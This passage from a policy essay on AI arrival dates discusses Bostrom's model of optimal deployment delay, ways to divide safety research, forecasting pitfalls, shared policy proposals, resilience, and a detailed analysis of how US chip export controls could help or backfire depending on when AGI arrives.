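Here P is the present risk of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk that a year of research removes, and m is the yearly chance of dying from something else, about 2.5% for someone with 40 years left. The left side is the drop in risk from one more year of research. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and therefore missing a launch that would have gone well. If P is 20% and r is 20%, people should wait about three years, until the risk has fallen to 11%. If P starts at 50%, they should wait about seven years.

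Most of the recommended waits in Bostrom's tables are shorter than ten years. In many cases he favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the real system.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive today, and its result depends mostly on that choice. If future generations count too, ordinary deaths are no longer the main reason not to wait, because humanity survives them. The main reason becomes the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. If that chance is an illustrative 0.1% a year, the same formula gives a best wait of about 17 years instead of three, until the risk from AI is down to around 0.5%. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best on this view, and leaves a full analysis of it to later work.

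There are other reasons to doubt the case for haste. Many people would refuse to risk dying now for a chance at centuries of extra life, and Bostrom finds that the best wait gets longer when he allows for this. Cures also need trials, factories and doctors, so delaying superintelligence by a year might delay them by less than a year. The plan to hurry and then pause depends on companies stopping when their product is most valuable. It would also fail if AI became dangerous inside a company before anyone deployed it.

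Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, and some depend on the date. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A short pause could become a permanent ban. An exemption for national security could move the most dangerous work into the military. These objections are strong against a pause that starts now and lasts for decades, but much weaker against preparing the means for a short pause later. Bostrom also warns that his results don't support any particular policy without further analysis.

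### How to divide safety work

Safety researchers can also gain time by starting slow work early. Some of their methods can already be used on current systems, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, testing it for dangerous abilities and limiting what it can access. These would be most of the methods available if transformative AI arrived in two years.

Other work has long lead times. In his essay for Forethought, Ord mentions founding research fields, doing foundational research, training students and rising through the ranks of government. The value of such work depends heavily on when AI arrives, as training shows. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and each of them trains two more every five years. If the students stay and do the same, the field has 300 researchers after five years and 8,100 after twenty. If AI arrives in three years, the field still has 100 researchers, and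 they have spent part of their time teaching.

Public institutions take time to build. A testing agency has to hire specialists, get legal access to companies' models and learn which results to trust. It can do some useful work in its first year, but a government can't create an experienced agency during an emergency.

The reason AI is late also matters. If progress plateaus, methods that work on today's language models would stay useful, and researchers could spend years improving them. But many of those methods could be useless by the time AGI arrives if the delay is because it needs a new design. Ord points out that transformers did not exist nine years before he wrote his essay. Work on general questions, such as how to tell whether an AI's goals will stay the same in new situations, is better preparation for a new design.

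Bostrom's model suggests another reason to keep some capacity in reserve. If safety research speeds up sharply once AGI-level systems exist, the world will suddenly need many more people who can do it. A large field that had spent twenty years working on imperfect substitutes for those systems could use the few months of faster research much better than a small one.

### When a named year passes

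People who warn about AI can lose influence if they name a date. Ord says that academics who give a year may mean it as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of the press coverage of *AI 2027*. He fears that by 2035 safety advocates could have lost much of their power because the effects they described had still not arrived.

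Some policy researchers are already tired of predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Hashim's newsletter quotes Jeffrey Ding, who has studied AI since 2017 and says people around him have always thought AGI was two years away. Ding takes this as a reason to pay more attention to how AI spreads through the economy.

But it would be a mistake to relax as soon as a forecast fails. Kokotajlo's spring distribution, for example, gave a 27% chance of AI that equals top experts by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. If 2028 ended without it, and nothing else changed his mind, the chance of its arrival in the next two years would be (50 − 27)/(100 − 27), or about 32%. That is higher than the 27% he had given for the period through 2028, but the public would be least willing to listen at that point.

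Ord advises against statements that would discredit the speaker if AI came late. People can still discuss the near future by giving probabilities. Someone who says "There is a one-in-four chance by 2028" is not discredited if AI hasn't arrived by then, and they can add what they would expect to see next. Journalists probably keep printing dates because a date makes a better headline than a probability.

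### Measures that both camps support

Some policies don't depend on winning the argument about dates. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* authors Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen joined Kapoor and Narayanan to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Several of them had met at a workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. They agreed on these measures, among others:

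- Developers should publish their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
- AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
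- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself out of public view.

The policies have held up better than the forecasts that came with them. The group expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but OpenAI's agents solved the fluid-flow problem less than a year after that forecast. This doesn't make any of the five measures less useful, and the last has become more urgent now that Anthropic expects AI to double its pace of progress and keeps much of the evidence private.

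Both sides want research on alignment, which means training AI to act on people's values and intentions, and both want safeguards that work even if alignment fails. But Kapoor and Narayanan think such safeguards can provide much of the protection needed, while *AI 2027* expects them to fail against AI that is far more capable than people. The two sides would probably disagree about what to do if an audit went badly. The first might restrict how people use the system, while the second might want to stop its development.

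### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning each model, or keeping the best ones out of the wrong hands, will be enough. If anyone can download a model that finds software flaws, hospitals are safer when they can install fixes within hours and keep treating patients while their computers are down.

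Slowing AI can help with this, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that it can provide valuable time. They object to treating the existing order as the goal, and give the example of resistance to driverless cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

Resilience works well if AI progress plateaus or transformative AI takes a long time to arrive, because societies have time to build it and can also use it against ordinary accidents and attacks. If transformative AI arrives early, only quick measures such as backups, emergency staff and faster software repairs would be ready, while better laboratories for detecting new diseases would take longer. Resilience defends better against people who misuse AI than against an AI that could overcome many defences at once, so it can't replace alignment work if such a system is only a few years away. Being able to run a city's water supply by hand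 helps on any timeline, and engineers can start practising this year.

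## How the arrival date changes chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to limit Chinese access to computing power and stay ahead of China in AI. These controls could strengthen America's position if AGI comes soon but weaken it if AGI comes late.

### The rules from 2022 to the end of 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. Chris McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the goal was to stop China from gathering the enormous numbers of chips needed to develop and run AI at scale. A year later the government tightened its rules on chips and chip-making machines to close loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip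 with data.

Policy then moved toward both tighter and looser controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system. TIME reported that OpenAI's o3 model had led many people in Washington to expect AGI sooner, which strengthened the case for the rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of any such chip to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to American customers.

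The rules became stricter again later in the year. Guidance in May confirmed that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips even outside China, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to what it now calls "super intelligence" chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) sets out the main changes:

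- Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
- Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

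### The backfire argument

The argument that these controls could backfire goes roughly as follows:

1. Controls reduce the computing power that China can get.
2. They also make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, which pays for a rival industry.
3. China loses imports at once, but the rival industry needs many years to become competitive.
4. Controls therefore help the United States most if AGI comes soon, and may leave China stronger if it comes late.

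Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years since the first controls to get good at making chips. He says the White House considered this problem when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

People on both sides of the debate agree that timing matters. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) describes an article by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who think the right policy depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a plateau. They favour very strict controls if superintelligence is achievable. The Brookings commentary itself supported looser controls because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall. Progress continued through the rest of 2026, but the commentary's reasoning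 still applies for anyone who expects a plateau later.

### How much computing power China loses

China still makes very little AI computing power of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

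Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of servers and cooling, that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. This is more than Huawei's output for 2026, although the smuggled chips probably arrived over several years.

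Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, which suggests renting was a large gap in the controls.

Even without the controls, China would probably have fewer chips than the United States. According to another Brookings analysis, Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The analysis attributes the gap to limited capital as well as the controls. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get the chips. If money is the main limit, the controls reduce China's computing power by less than the gap suggests.

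CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, implies that the controls may hurt China more as time passes. Harithas argues that China's total number of chips matters less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough to train a leading model. China could match clusters of 100,000 chips by combining smuggled, weakened and domestic ones, but this will no longer work if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030. On this view, the controls are most effective after the next few years and before China can mass-produce good chips.

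### The gap between the best models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. According to The Decoder, a US government test put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind and showed that the gap was widening. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models in early December 2026.

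Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at only 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months because it can shrink as both models approach a test's maximum score.

If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, an eight-month lag amounts to a gap of about 3.8-fold. Nvidia outproduces Huawei by a factor of about 25. Smuggled and rented chips explain some of the difference between these two factors, and Chinese developers can also learn from published research. American critics also accuse them of stealing intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

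A seven-month lead in 2026 could be very valuable if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027, but it will probably make little difference if AGI is twenty years away.

### Whether the controls created a rival

Chinese companies have switched to Chinese chips. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, would expand advanced production from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. The Cipher Brief concludes that the controls gained time but also helped create an industry independent of the West.

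But China wanted such an industry long before 2022. In 2014 it published a plan to lead every part of the chip supply chain by 2030 and started a $26.1 billion fund, according to Contrary Research. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former Biden White House official, says the turning point was the first Trump administration's action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. After that, China's leaders thought it was risky to rely on American technology.

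According to Brookings, China also attached conditions to H200 imports to protect its drive for self-reliance. It would therefore probably have built much of its chip industry without the 2022 controls, and lifting them now might not win back Chinese customers. Only the growth that the controls added to China's chip industry should count against them.

So far, that growth hasn't closed the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign memory that will probably run out in 2026. If it then used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

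Forecasts for 2030 are less certain. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s that year, about 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. By 2035 China will have had a lot of practice, as Ord says, but Nvidia and its suppliers will have had just as much, with better machines.

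### When the lines would cross

A simple example shows how the controls could help at first and backfire later. Suppose China's own output starts at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. With controls, this share grows by 20% a year because Chinese companies have to buy Chinese chips. Without controls, it grows by only 10% a year, but China also imports chips equal to 20% of Nvidia's output. That is close to the 20–25% of revenue that Nvidia earned in China before the controls. After t years, China's computing power as a share of Nvidia's output is:

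with controls: 4% × 1.2^t

without controls: 20% + 4% × 1.1^t

The growth rates are illustrative, and the example leaves out smuggling and renting.

| Year | China's share with controls | Without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 24% |
| 2030 | 8% | 26% |
| 2035 | 21% | 29% |
| **2037 (lines cross)** | **about 31%** | **about 31%** |
| 2040 | 51% | 35% |

US chip export controls will have cut China's computing power by about two-thirds if AGI arrives in 2030, but increased it by almost half if AGI arrives in 2040. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, so on these numbers the controls would be about as likely to help the United States as to hurt it.

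The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Lines cross in |
|---|---|
| China would import only half as many chips | 2035 |
| Its own share grows 30% a year with controls | 2033 |
| It grows 15% a year with controls | 2042 |
| It grows 12% a year with controls | 2050 |
| It falls to 1% by 2028, then grows as in the example | 2046 |
| Controls don't make it grow any faster | Never |

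The crossing depends most on how much the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Nobody can measure this directly, because we can't see how the industry would have developed without them. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will fall further behind through 2028 is evidence for a late crossing, but it is weaker evidence about the 2030s, when China could have far more memory and new ways to build chips. Forethought's assumption that China is more likely to lead on later dates also depends partly on the controls' effect on that growth.

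### Finished chips and the machines that make them

Controls on manufacturing equipment hold up better if AGI comes late, because they limit the growth of China's own industry. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several steps on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from making anything denser than a 5-nanometre-class chip until at least the end of the decade. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028.

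A finished chip is useful for only a few years. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would be a serious setback for the United States if AGI arrived by 2030. By 2040 the H200s would be worn out or obsolete, but a lithography machine sold to China in 2026 might still be printing chips, and Chinese engineers would have learned from it.

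A government that expected AGI by 2030 would have good reason to restrict exports of both chips and chipmaking machines to China. If it was confident that AGI was decades away, it could allow chip sales, which might take some customers from Huawei, while keeping the machines out. If it was unsure when AGI would arrive, it would still have a strong case for restricting the machines, but the case for restricting chips would depend on how likely early arrival was.

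Equipment controls could still fail over twenty years. Harithas mentions reports that Huawei was testing its own extreme-ultraviolet machine and hoped to mass-produce chips with it by 2027, though Epoch AI doubts that Chinese machines will be ready before 2030. Huawei also plans to make up for its less advanced manufacturing by stacking layers of circuits. It is using this method in smartphone chips first, from 2026, and plans to extend it to AI chips in 2030.

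Many of the tools for bonding those layers are outside the controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Controls on bonding tools could slow Huawei down but would need other governments' support, because Besi is Dutch and another important supplier, EV Group, is Austrian.

### Taiwan

TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan, and Ord warns that China may have invaded the island by 2035, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. This risk adds up over time. If, for illustration, the chance of an invasion or blockade were 2% a year, the cumulative chance would be about 4% over two years, 17% over nine and 33% over twenty.

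Losing Taiwan would also make any backfire much worse. In the example, China's own factories produce 21% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2035 with controls, and 9% without them. Suppose a war cut Nvidia's output by four-fifths and ended chip sales to China. If China's factories kept running, they would produce slightly more than Nvidia with controls, but only about half as much without them. Chips that China had imported earlier would narrow the difference for a few years.

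Factories outside Taiwan, such as those TSMC is building in Arizona, would reduce the danger. They take years to build, so they could help little if AGI arrived in 2028 but would help more the later it arrived.
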